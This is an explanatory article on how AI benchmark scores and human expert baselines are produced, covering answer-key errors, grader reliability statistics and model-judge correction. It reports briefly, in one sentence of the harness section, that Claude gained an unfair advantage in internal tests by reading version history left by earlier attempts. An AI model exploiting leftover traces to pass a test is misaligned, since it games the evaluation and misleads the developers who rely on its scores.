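# Human expert baselines and quality control in AI evaluations

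## How an AI score is produced and compared with people

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems. An evaluator runs a model on every item, a person or a program marks each answer right or wrong, and the share of right answers is the score. These scores have influenced the field for decades. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a poor result on a speech-recognition benchmark in 1987 helped cause a long slump in AI funding, and a neural network's success on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 helped end it.

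A percentage score is hard to interpret on its own, so evaluators often compare it with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people, called baseliners, on the same tasks. If the baseliners have relevant professional or research experience, the 
result is an expert baseline. Developers use benchmark scores in decisions about release and safety, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, so a score that is too high or too low can mislead them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards institute, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

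### One item, from writing to score

A simple item might read, "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:05. How many minutes does the journey take?" The item's author stores 85 in the answer key, the list of answers that count as correct. The model receives the question without the key and replies. A grader then marks the reply as pass or fail. The grader may be a string match (a program that compares characters), a suite of tests that runs the model's code, a person, or a second language model, called a model judge.

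A false fail is a correct answer that the grader rejects. For example, a string match looking for "85" rejects the reply "1 hour 25 minutes". A false pass is a wrong or incomplete answer that the grader accepts, as when the model replies that the journey takes 95 minutes at an average speed of 85 km/h and a program that searches the reply for "85" accepts it.

An item can also be broken, meaning that its key, wording or tests prevent the score from reflecting whether the task was done. For example, if the train crosses into another time zone and the question leaves this out, nobody can work out the answer. A wrong key also breaks an item and causes both kinds of grading error. If the item's writer miscounts and stores 95 as the key, every correct reply fails and a model that makes the same mistake passes.

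Real items are produced in the same way, at greater expense. To build the mathematics benchmark in *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) gathered questions from 105 contributors and paid between $36 and $3,623 for each accepted question. Contributors to the main submission system had to supply a full solution and an explicit final answer. The team then gave these questions to a panel of freely downloadable models and reserved the hardest section for questions that all of the models failed. A question with a wrong answer key can also pass this filter, because the models' correct answers are marked as failures. Two reviewers therefore compared the models' solutions with the contributors' own, asked for clarification where the solutions disagreed, and corrected 87 items.

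*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommends writing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. It describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computing tasks, in which an item could ask for a script without naming a file path, while the tests looked for the script at one particular path. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps with tools, could write a perfect script and still fail. In another case, the instructions asked agents to reach a stated threshold but the grader required them to exceed it, so models were penalised for following the instructions. When a strong model fails an item on all of many attempts, Anthropic considers a fault in the item more likely than a lack of ability in the model.

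Software called the harness passes each question to the model, supplies tools and records what happens. An agent's score therefore reflects both the model and its harness. The harness can expose traces of earlier attempts. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by previous attempts. Developers can also make configuration mistakes. Nineteen days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, OpenAI corrected its scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the runs.

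Faults in an evaluation can greatly lower a model's score. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader penalised 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had a random element that made exact reproduction impossible. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Because these changes were made together, the effect of the grader alone can't be separated, but the first score clearly understated what the model could do.

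Errors can also inflate a model's score. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions could fail. Others checked so little of the requested feature that incomplete work could pass. A reader who knows only that a benchmark contains broken tasks therefore cannot tell whether to adjust the score up or down.

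A model judge is less brittle than string matching. Soohak used one to decide whether two answers were mathematically equivalent, so that a fraction could match its decimal form. The judge received the stored answer and the evaluated model's final answer but not the question, so it could not detect when the stored answer was wrong.

A model can solve an item on one attempt and miss it on the next, so evaluators also have to choose how to score repeated attempts. Son and colleagues collected three responses to each question. Their "avg@3" is the average share of correct responses, and their "pass@3" counts a question as solved if any of the three is correct. On the hardest section, the same responses gave Google's Gemini-3-Pro an avg@3 of 30.4% and a pass@3 of 44.1%. A stricter rule counts only items that the model solves every time. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent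 attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its chance of succeeding every time is p^k. For p = 0.75 and k = 3, the chance of at least one success is about 98%, and the chance of three successes is about 42%.

The last step compares the average with a human figure, though the people and the model may have worked under different conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that human participants may receive instructions and practice trials while the model gets only the question. The people who attempted Soohak problems had a nominal four and a half hours, whereas the models had a budget of tokens (the fragments of text they read and write), and one limit can't be converted into the other. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose that people and models should at least have the same instructions, response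 format and access to tools.

### Which people the score is compared with

Whether a model's score of 40% is impressive depends on the test. For example, OpenAI's 2026 safety document for GPT-5.5 Instant reports four evaluations of biological laboratory knowledge, each with a different human figure for comparison.

| Test | Human figure | Position of a model at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images | 22.1%, the median expert in the field | Far above |
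| TroubleshootingBench, on errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 PhD experts | Slightly above |
| ProtocolQA, on errors in published protocols | 54%, the consensus figure from a study of 19 PhD scientists | Below |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 80%, the expert consensus | Half the human figure |

How hard a human baseline is to beat depends on the statistic as well as the test. A median describes a typical expert, an 80th percentile describes a strong one, and a consensus figure draws on several experts. The phrase "above human level" therefore has no meaning unless the writer specifies which humans. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes single figures for an "average person" or an "expert" because the result changes with the benchmark and the sample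 of people. The comparison may be with laypeople, trained professionals, specialists in the exact field, the best individual, a group working together, or a perfect score.

Laypeople vary, so a comparison with them depends on who is tested. Burnell and colleagues propose recruiting a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and reporting the percentage of them that a system outperforms. Romero and colleagues want the whole world population as the reference, and use a language model to extrapolate to it from existing test results. Most baselines use whoever was easy to recruit. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether readers can tell if "they" refers to one person or several. Paid online workers were right 69.0% of the time, while local students, who spoke English as a second language, were right 80.8% of the time. A model that scored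 75% would beat the online workers but not the students. Online workers who had declared expertise in English did no better than the rest, at 68.5%, possibly because the recruitment platform had not made clear what kind of expertise it meant.

The word "expert" can likewise mean a general professional or a specialist. *SFBench* (2026), a benchmark on the feasibility of claims in materials science, found that experts are often very accurate on narrow topics but only moderately accurate outside them. Even two people from the same subfield could not always judge each other's claims with confidence. A human baseline can therefore depend on whether participants answer every question or only those in their own field. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the median expert biologist scored below 31%, according to a figure from the biosecurity group SecureBio in the *Beam Model Technical Report*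 (2026). Those biologists answered questions chosen to fit their expertise, so biologists answering the whole test would presumably have scored even lower. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, asks anyone who claims an "expert" baseline to state the field.

A baseline built from the best individual performance is much more demanding. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing AI experiments, recruited 24 baseliners with directly relevant research experience. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline for that task. A model that falls short of the baseline across the whole benchmark may therefore be losing to a composite of different people's best attempts, rather than to any one person. The baseline also tends to rise as more people attempt each task.

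The difficulty is greater with groups, because the human score can be that of one team working together or the combined successes of several separate teams. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 competition in which eight teams of four or five people, a mix of strong undergraduates and subject experts, spent four and a half hours on 23 problems from a hard mathematics benchmark. The average team solved 19%, with most teams between 13% and 26%. Together the teams solved about 35%, counting every problem that at least one of them got right. OpenAI's model o4-mini-medium solved 22%, which was more than the average team but less than the eight teams combined. The combined figure counts up to eight human attempts at each problem against the model's one, while the average understates what a team with experts in every topic could do.

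Epoch AI also tried to convert these results to the full benchmark, which has a different mix of difficulty. The conversion put the human scores at about 30% and 52%. It put the model's score at about 37%, but the model had scored only 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch AI doubted that the adjustment was any good, and the mismatch suggests that a baseline from a sample of items does not transfer easily to the rest.

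On Soohak, five teams of five people attempted 79 problems and together solved 50.6%. Gemini-3-Pro solved 60.8% and was the only model to exceed that combined score. More advanced qualifications do not guarantee a higher baseline, since the team of PhD-level researchers did worse than the best undergraduate teams, whose members had trained for mathematical olympiads. Son and colleagues attribute this to the format, because a short session across many topics favours contest skills over deep knowledge of one area.

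Pooling opinions doesn't always help either. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports a study in which 15 experts looked at pairs of web page designs and predicted which had done better with real visitors. They were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right in 24 of 50 cases. The experts agreed with one another fairly strongly, which suggests they shared a mistaken idea of what works. Because their accuracy was close to chance, a model could beat them and still be of little use.

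A perfect score is yet another kind of reference, and readers can easily mistake a claim that people can solve every item for a claim that people score 100%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, which members of the public played in a San Francisco test centre. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* calls the benchmark "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people beat each game. In the foundation's published results for the 25 public games, people won 145 of 342 plays, or 42%.

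The benchmark scores players by comparing the number of actions they take with a human baseline. The foundation changed that baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player, so a score of 100% means taking no more actions than the median player on every level. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% and had beaten the human baseline on 96% of levels, a result it described as effectively "human parity". A typical member of the public would fall well short of that score, since most plays of the public games ended without a win.

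## What statistics says about wrong keys and unreliable graders

Two numbers describe how reliable a grader is. Its sensitivity, q1, is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, q0, is the share of incorrect answers it rejects. The grader therefore wrongly rejects 1 − q1 of the correct answers (false fails) and wrongly accepts 1 − q0 of the incorrect ones (false passes). An evaluator can use these two numbers to calculate how far a reported score is likely to be from the true score.

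### From true accuracy to reported score

Suppose a model answers a share θ of the items correctly. The grader accepts q1 of those answers, which adds θq1 to the score. The model gets the remaining 1 − θ wrong, and the grader mistakenly accepts 1 − q0 of those. The expected score p is the sum of the two:

p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones. A model that answers half the questions correctly gets 45 points from its correct answers and 10 from its incorrect ones, for a score of 55%. A model that answers 90% correctly gets 81 and 2, for a score of 83%. The grader overstates the weaker model's score and understates the stronger model's, which shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 28.

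Each extra point of true accuracy adds only q1 + q0 − 1 points to the score, or 0.7 here. This quantity, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. With the grader above, a model that gets everything wrong still scores 20%, and a perfect model scores 90%. The two kinds of error cancel only when θ equals (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1), which here is two thirds. The grader scores models below that accuracy too high and models above it too low, so testing only weak or only strong models would give a misleading picture of its bias.

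Solving the equation for θ gives a correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1)/(q1 + q0 − 1)

For the stronger model, (0.83 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7 recovers the true 90%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

### Wrong keys near the top of the scale

A wrong answer key has a similar effect to an unreliable grader, but its errors fall on the same items every time. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong and a model answers 98% of items correctly, whether or not the key is right. The model passes 98% of the items with correct keys, or 93.1% of the whole benchmark. If its wrong answers never match a wrong key, it fails all the other items, and its recorded error rate is 6.9%. Items with wrong keys account for 5 of those 6.9 percentage points, or nearly three quarters of the recorded errors.

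The same keys matter much less for a weaker model. If a model is truly right on 60% of items, it scores 57%, and the wrong keys account for only 12% of its recorded errors. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes but the wrong keys remain, so the keys account for a growing share of recorded errors. Progress also becomes harder to see. A model that improves from 98% to 99% has halved its real errors, but its recorded error rate falls only from 6.9% to about 6%. A perfect model would score 95%, and a higher score would be suspicious because the model would have to match some of the wrong keys, perhaps after seeing them in training.

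Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined samples from fifteen older benchmarks, many of which researchers had stopped using because scores were so high. On most of them, faulty keys or questions accounted for more than half of the models' failures. Even after the team corrected or removed the faulty items, none of the models it tested got a perfect score on most of the benchmarks. One of the remaining items describes a person who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". Most of the models, which dated from January 2025 or earlier, wrongly took "it" to mean the pen.

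Wrong keys can also be a serious problem at low scores if a benchmark's developers keep only the items that models fail. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate items, 20 of them with wrong keys, and a screening model that is right 90% of the time. The model fails all 20 items with wrong keys and 98 of the other 980. Among the 118 items kept, the share with wrong keys is 17%, up from 2% in the original pool. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports this kind of effect in vision benchmarks. For the five most accurate models on one benchmark, 42% to 48% of recorded errors were on images that an earlier relabeling effort or a pair of model judges had flagged as mislabeled.

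### Why raw agreement can flatter a grader

To check a grader, evaluators often ask an expert to mark a sample of the same answers and then report how often the two agree. This can be misleading when most of the answers are correct. Suppose the expert and the grader each mark 100 answers:

| | Expert: correct | Expert: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: pass | 86 | 8 | 94 |
| Grader: fail | 4 | 2 | 6 |
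| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The grader and the expert agree on 88 of 100 answers, but the grader caught only two of the ten incorrect ones, so its specificity is 20%. A program that passed every answer would have agreed with the expert on 90.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which the two would agree if each kept its overall pass rate but their verdicts were unrelated. Here it is 0.94 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.10, or 0.852. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.852)/(1 − 0.852), or about 0.19. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance, which is what the program that passed everything would get.

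Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the answers being graded as well as on the grader. The earlier grader had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. If it grades a model that is right half the time, its raw agreement with the truth is 85% and its kappa is 0.70. If the model is right 90% of the time, raw agreement rises to 89% but kappa falls to 0.53, even though the grader's error rates are the same. Publishing sensitivity and specificity is therefore more useful than publishing either raw agreement or kappa alone.

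High agreement with the truth also doesn't guarantee that a grader ranks models correctly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a grader agrees with the truth on a share r of answers, its errors could all go in one direction and shift a model's score by 1 − r. If the errors favour one model and penalise another, the ranking is guaranteed to be correct only when the true gap is larger than 2(1 − r). With 85% agreement, that is 30 points. This is a worst case, but leading models often differ by only a few points, and a guarantee for a two-point gap would require agreement above 99%.

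### Correcting a score with human labels

The correction formula requires values for q1 and q0, which evaluators rarely know. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose estimating them from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the model judge have marked. They estimate q1 as the share of truly correct answers that the judge accepts, and q0 as the share of truly incorrect answers that it rejects.

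These estimates are uncertain, and dividing by J magnifies the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues therefore build a confidence interval that allows for error in both samples. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected score is:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²q1(1 − q1)/m1]/J²

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge marked, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the calibration set. Suppose the judge marks 83% of a model's 1,000 answers as correct, and people have labeled a calibration set of 100 incorrect and 100 correct answers, which gives estimates of 0.9 for q1 and 0.8 for q0. A conventional 95% interval, which treats the judge as perfect, runs from about 81% to 85% and misses the true value of 90%. The corrected estimate is 90%, plus or minus about 8 points. Unlimited further verdicts from the judge would narrow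 the margin only to about 7.6 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

For a strong model, the error in q1 dominates, so it is better to label more correct answers than incorrect ones. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten answers of each kind as a pilot, then dividing the remaining labels between the two kinds to make the interval as short as possible.

In their simulations, with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers, the conventional interval almost never contained the true score, except at a few levels of accuracy. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time, as intended. They also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' replies. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models, but the intervals were wide, spanning 18 to 27 percentage points.

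An evaluator with human labels could also skip the judge and average the labels. Under Lee and colleagues' formulas, if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, using the judge reduces the variance of the estimate only when both exceed about 85%, and only for models of middling accuracy. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

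A calibration applies only to the judge as it was when calibrated, including its prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that the balance of accepted and rejected examples in a judge's prompt could inflate the reported accuracy but never lowered it. The paper recommends using balanced examples and averaging over at least four different selections of them. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested seven freely downloadable judges on 250 items and found that a judge's repeated verdicts on the same item were strongly correlated, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent verdicts.

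Collecting more verdicts generally doesn't remove the need for trusted labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that when a judge compares answers in pairs, the comparisons alone cannot separate the quality of an answer from the judge's taste in presentation. Separating them requires either some trusted labels or a design that shows the judge the same content in different styles.

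### When a grader treats two models differently

The analysis so far assumes that the grader has the same error rates for every model. If its error rates differ between models, it can give different scores to models that are equally accurate. Suppose two models each answer 80% of items correctly, and the grader's specificity is 0.8 for both. Its sensitivity is 0.95 for the first model and 0.85 for the second, perhaps because it penalizes the second model's style. The first model then scores 80% and the second 72%.

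Correction can widen this false gap. If the evaluator measures the judge's error rates on the first model's answers and applies them to both models, the first model's corrected score is still 80%, but the second's falls to about 69%, so the gap grows from 8 points to nearly 11. Sharing a calibration in this way halves the labelling needed to compare two models, and Lee and colleagues' method permits it as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct.

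Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that condition on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Two judges read the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer. In biology, Gemma was truly ahead by 4.8 points. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and the estimates of Gemma's lead varied wildly:

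| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction formula, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction formula, calibrated on each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The shared calibration gave a confident answer in the wrong direction. Calibrating on each model separately took twice as many human labels and gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ instead starts from the human-marked score and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts, giving them less weight when the judge is poor. It was the only method that put Gemma clearly ahead, but it overstated the lead so much that its interval excluded the true figure.

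In mathematics the judge was better, and the difference in J between the models was small enough to be due to chance. The true difference between the models' scores was only 0.3 points, but Gemma appeared to be 4.6 points behind without correction and 8.9 points behind with the shared correction. Fiedler therefore treats J and the difference in J as warning signs that can show a comparison is unsafe but can't prove it safe. He recommends reporting both with confidence intervals and making weaker claims when they look bad. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers another correction that can allow the judge's error rates to vary between groups of answers.

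Dorner and colleagues prove that when models are better than the judge, the judge can completely reverse their ranking on questions with two possible answers. Suppose the key is a judge's answers to 100 true-or-false questions, 80 of them right. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, for 85 correct answers. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, for 95. Model A matches the judge on the 80 that both get right and the 15 that both get wrong, so it scores 95%. Model B matches the judge on only 5 of the judge's mistakes, so it scores 85%. A model loses a point each time it avoids one of the judge's mistakes. Real models' right answers don't overlap with the judge's this neatly, but when the team used Llama-3 70B's answers as the key for MMLU, an earlier version of the same exam, the order of the top ten models still changed considerably.

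### The argument that rankings survive noise

Many people use benchmarks only to find out which model is better, and noise is much less harmful for that purpose. If a grader has the same error rates for every model and J is above zero, the gaps between models shrink but their order stays the same. In the opening example, the better model was still ahead by 28 points.

There is some evidence that this happens in practice. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) cites HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where stricter tests cut models' scores by up to 19–29% but hardly changed their order, apart from a few near-ties. *DiagFlowBench* (2026), a test of how models handle unexpected replies in diagnostic conversations, calculated that its judge's errors could have shifted a model's rate of the main failure it studied by at most 8.7 points, without changing the order of the ten models.

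Near-ties are common at the top of a leaderboard, though, where people most want to know the order. *AI Cartography* (2026) estimated models' general ability from many benchmarks while controlling for noise of all kinds, including wrong keys. The new ranking correlated well with the original (0.86), and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% remained in the top 1%.

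In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) conclude that cleaning labels can waste money. In their setup, an evaluator wants to identify the better of two classifiers that answer yes-or-no questions, and can afford a fixed number of labels from imperfect annotators. The evaluator can collect several labels per item and take a majority vote, or label more items once each. Dorner and Hardt prove that if the budget is large enough, one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better classifier. In a numerical search over nearly five billion combinations of settings, one label per item was always best for small budgets too.

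Only items on which two classifiers disagree affect the gap between them. If each label is right with probability q, a true gap of ε becomes an expected gap of (2q − 1)ε. With q = 0.8, a gap of 5 points shrinks to 3. A majority vote of three annotators is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the expected gap to about 4 points, an improvement of 32%. The same money would buy one label each for three times as many items. The expected gap would stay at 3 points, but it would be about 73% larger relative to random variation, because precision grows with the square root of the number of items.

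The theorem assumes that annotators are right more often than wrong and that their errors are independent. If an item misleads most annotators in the same way, a majority vote repeats their mistake, and adding items with the same flaw does not help. The theorem also assumes that labels are at least as accurate on the items that only the better classifier gets right as on those that only the worse one gets right. Suppose the better classifier alone is right on 10% of items, where 70% of labels are correct, and the worse one alone is right on 6%, where 90% are correct. The true gap is 4 points in favour of the better classifier, but the expected recorded gap is 0.8 points in favour of the worse one. Adding more items would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking. Dorner and Hardt note that this can happen when the worse classifier has seen part of the test set in training. The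 theorem also makes a more technical assumption, that the difficulty of labelling does not vary much more among the items that only the worse classifier gets right than among those that only the better one gets right.

The result also assumes that new items cost almost nothing, which is reasonable for photographs or social media posts but not for expert-written problems such as those in Soohak. The theorem concerns rankings, and Dorner and Hardt make an exception for evaluators who need to know a classifier's actual accuracy. Comparisons with an expert baseline often fall under that exception, because the human figure may come from a different grader or study, in which case the same errors may not affect both figures. Even for rankings, Dorner and Hardt advise first collecting several labels on a small sample to check whether the instructions are ambiguous and whether the annotators have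 the right expertise.

### How much labelling a model judge can save

Dorner and colleagues show that a model judge's noisy but very cheap labels can only partly reduce the need for expert labels. They consider methods that use randomly sampled expert labels to remove the judge's bias. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the expert labels can be worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the expert's verdicts and the judge's.

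If the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own accuracy, ρ² is at most one half. The judge can then at most halve the number of expert labels needed, for example from 1,000 to 500. Such a judge makes at least as many grading errors as the model makes mistakes, so its verdicts don't reliably show where those mistakes are.

The saving is often smaller. For the grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and a model that is right 90% of the time, the best possible factor is about 1.45, so the evaluator would still need nearly 690 labels. In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with expert preferences, Dorner and colleagues found factors below two except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Having the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little,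 but the factor stayed below two when the judge was weaker than the model it judged.

The limit doesn't apply when grading is much easier than answering, such as when the judge only has to compare a final number with a verified solution. Dorner and colleagues show more generally that if the judge makes a fraction ε as many errors as the evaluated model, it can reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many errors could cut the labels to a quarter at best, and one that makes a tenth as many could cut them to a twentieth.

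## Studies in which experts sit the same test as the model

Wrong answer keys and unreliable graders can distort a model's score. The human score it is compared with also depends on whom researchers recruit, how much they pay, how much time they allow, what they let participants look up, and how they combine many answers into one number. Any of these choices can change the human score by more than the gap between people and the model.

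*STREAM (ChemBio)* includes a checklist covering most of these decisions. Developers who publish a human baseline should state the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the test conditions and the resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences from the model's test, and justify the choice of statistic if it is neither the mean nor the measure used for the model. Those without a human baseline should explain why the comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible.

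### Averages, votes and best attempts

Suppose five experts answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. Their average score is 60%. A majority vote is right whenever at least three of them are right, which has a probability of:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If a group of five experts gets credit whenever at least one of them is correct, it misses a question only when all five are wrong, so it scores 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. A model that scores 75% beats the average expert (60%) by 15 points and the majority vote (68%) by 7, but falls 24 points short of the group's score when any correct answer counts. Counting any correct answer is a poor measure on yes-or-no questions, since five people tossing coins would score 97%. It makes more sense for problems with open answers, where lucky guesses are rare.

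The three figures move closer together when experts make the same mistakes. If all five always gave the same answer, each figure would be 60%.

Reporting the best expert's score introduces a different bias, because the highest score in a group partly reflects luck. If five equally able experts each had an expected score of 60% on a 50-question test, the highest of their scores would average about 68%. A "top expert" baseline can therefore be eight points too high.

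Luck also affects the experts' average score. The standard error of a share p calculated from n independent answers is √(p(1 − p)/n). If 60% of 50 answers are correct, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or about 6.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from 46% to 74%, so a model that scores 70% may be no better than the experts.

Fifty answers from five people, ten each, usually provide less information than fifty answers from fifty people, because each person's skill affects all ten of their answers. If the correlation between two answers from the same person is 0.1, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, compared with about 14 for fifty people. Asking the same five people more questions would reveal more about them but little about how other experts would do.

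### Experts inside and outside their own field

A benchmark may cover more subjects than any one person knows. Suppose a test covers four fields equally, and each expert correctly answers 40% of the questions in their own field and 10% of the rest. Experts would score 40% if they answered only the questions in their own field, but 17.5% if they took the whole test. A model that is right 30% of the time in every field would score higher than experts who took the whole test, but lower than the specialists in each field.

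GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, contains 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They wanted questions that a skilled person could not answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly, and that skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes on average.

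Someone who guessed every answer would score 25%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the specialists about 53%. Half an hour with web access clearly did not make up for specialist training. Motivation may account for part of the gap, because people who don't understand a question have more reason to give up on it.

Some sources also give a higher expert figure of 74%. According to the benchmark index labindex, it discounts clear mistakes that the experts recognised in retrospect. *Sanity Checks* instead describes the adjustment as removing flawed questions. The difference matters because a flawed question should be removed from the model's score too, whereas an expert's slip is a real error. The 74% figure is useful evidence that many of the experts' wrong answers were slips rather than disagreements with the answer key. A comparison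 with a model should use 65%, unless the model's clear mistakes are discounted in the same way.

Most current scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Rein and colleagues selected questions that both expert validators had answered correctly and most non-experts had got wrong. This selection inflates the validators' scores. If experts were right on a random 65% of questions, the two validators would score 100% on the selected questions, while a third expert would still score 65%. The index lists the validators' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%, so the selection must have included some questions that a validator got wrong. New experts would probably score lower than 81.3%, since the validators' answers helped determine which questions were selected.

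Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* prints the 65% expert score beside Diamond results, although that score is for the full set. The mismatch mattered while models scored between 65% and 81%, but it no longer affects the outcome. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out, and GPT-6 Astra has now reached 96.3%. People and models choose from the same four options, so the comparison supports the claim that leading models answer such questions more accurately than specialists. It provides much less evidence about research, which doesn't come with a list of possible answers.

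OpenAI cites a score of 22.1% for the median expert in virology. This figure comes from the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test, in which each expert answered questions matched to their specialty. Because experts answered different sets of questions, the fairest comparison would score the model separately on each expert's set and count how many experts it outscores.

A model may also be scored on different questions from the experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results for only the 107 questions that can be asked in text, because the other 172 require images, and cautions that these results do not represent performance on the complete test. They can't be compared directly with the 22.1%, because text questions may be easier or harder than those with images. Even if the questions matched, beating the experts would show that a model has more of this troubleshooting knowledge, not that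 it can complete a laboratory project.

### Teams competing for prizes

The mathematicians in Epoch AI's FrontierMath competition worked in teams, which reduced but did not remove the problem of narrow expertise. The competition took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on March 30, 2025, according to Epoch AI's call for entrants, *FrontierMath competition*. Entrants had to show exceptional mathematical ability, for example through a PhD or a very strong record in undergraduate contests. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants received $150 each.

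Epoch AI chose problems to suit the entrants. Seven general problems were accessible to strong undergraduates, and sixteen advanced ones covered topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Epoch AI acknowledged that this favoured the humans, but it wanted to compare reasoning and thought that models already had an overwhelming advantage in breadth of knowledge. However, none of the eight teams had an expert in all four advanced subjects.

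Participants could search the internet and write code but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team. The time limit allowed less than 12 minutes per problem if the whole team worked on them one at a time. Epoch AI thought more time might have improved the human scores substantially. The model, o4-mini-medium, had no comparable deadline for the whole set, though it took only 5 to 20 minutes per problem.

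Teams also competed for prizes on a slightly different score from the published baseline, which is the share of problems solved. For the prizes, an advanced problem earned two points and a general problem one, and teams gained an extra point for each subject in which they solved at least one problem. A team trying to win could sensibly spend time on an advanced problem in a new subject when two general problems would have raised its share more.

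The model scored 22% by solving five problems, while the average team solved between four and five. If the problems were a random sample from a larger set, the 95% interval for the model's score would run from about 10% to 42%, which includes both the average team's score and the teams' combined 35%. The model solved no problem that all the teams missed. On the eight problems that required the least background, the model scored about 50%, similar to the average team, while the teams together solved 75%.

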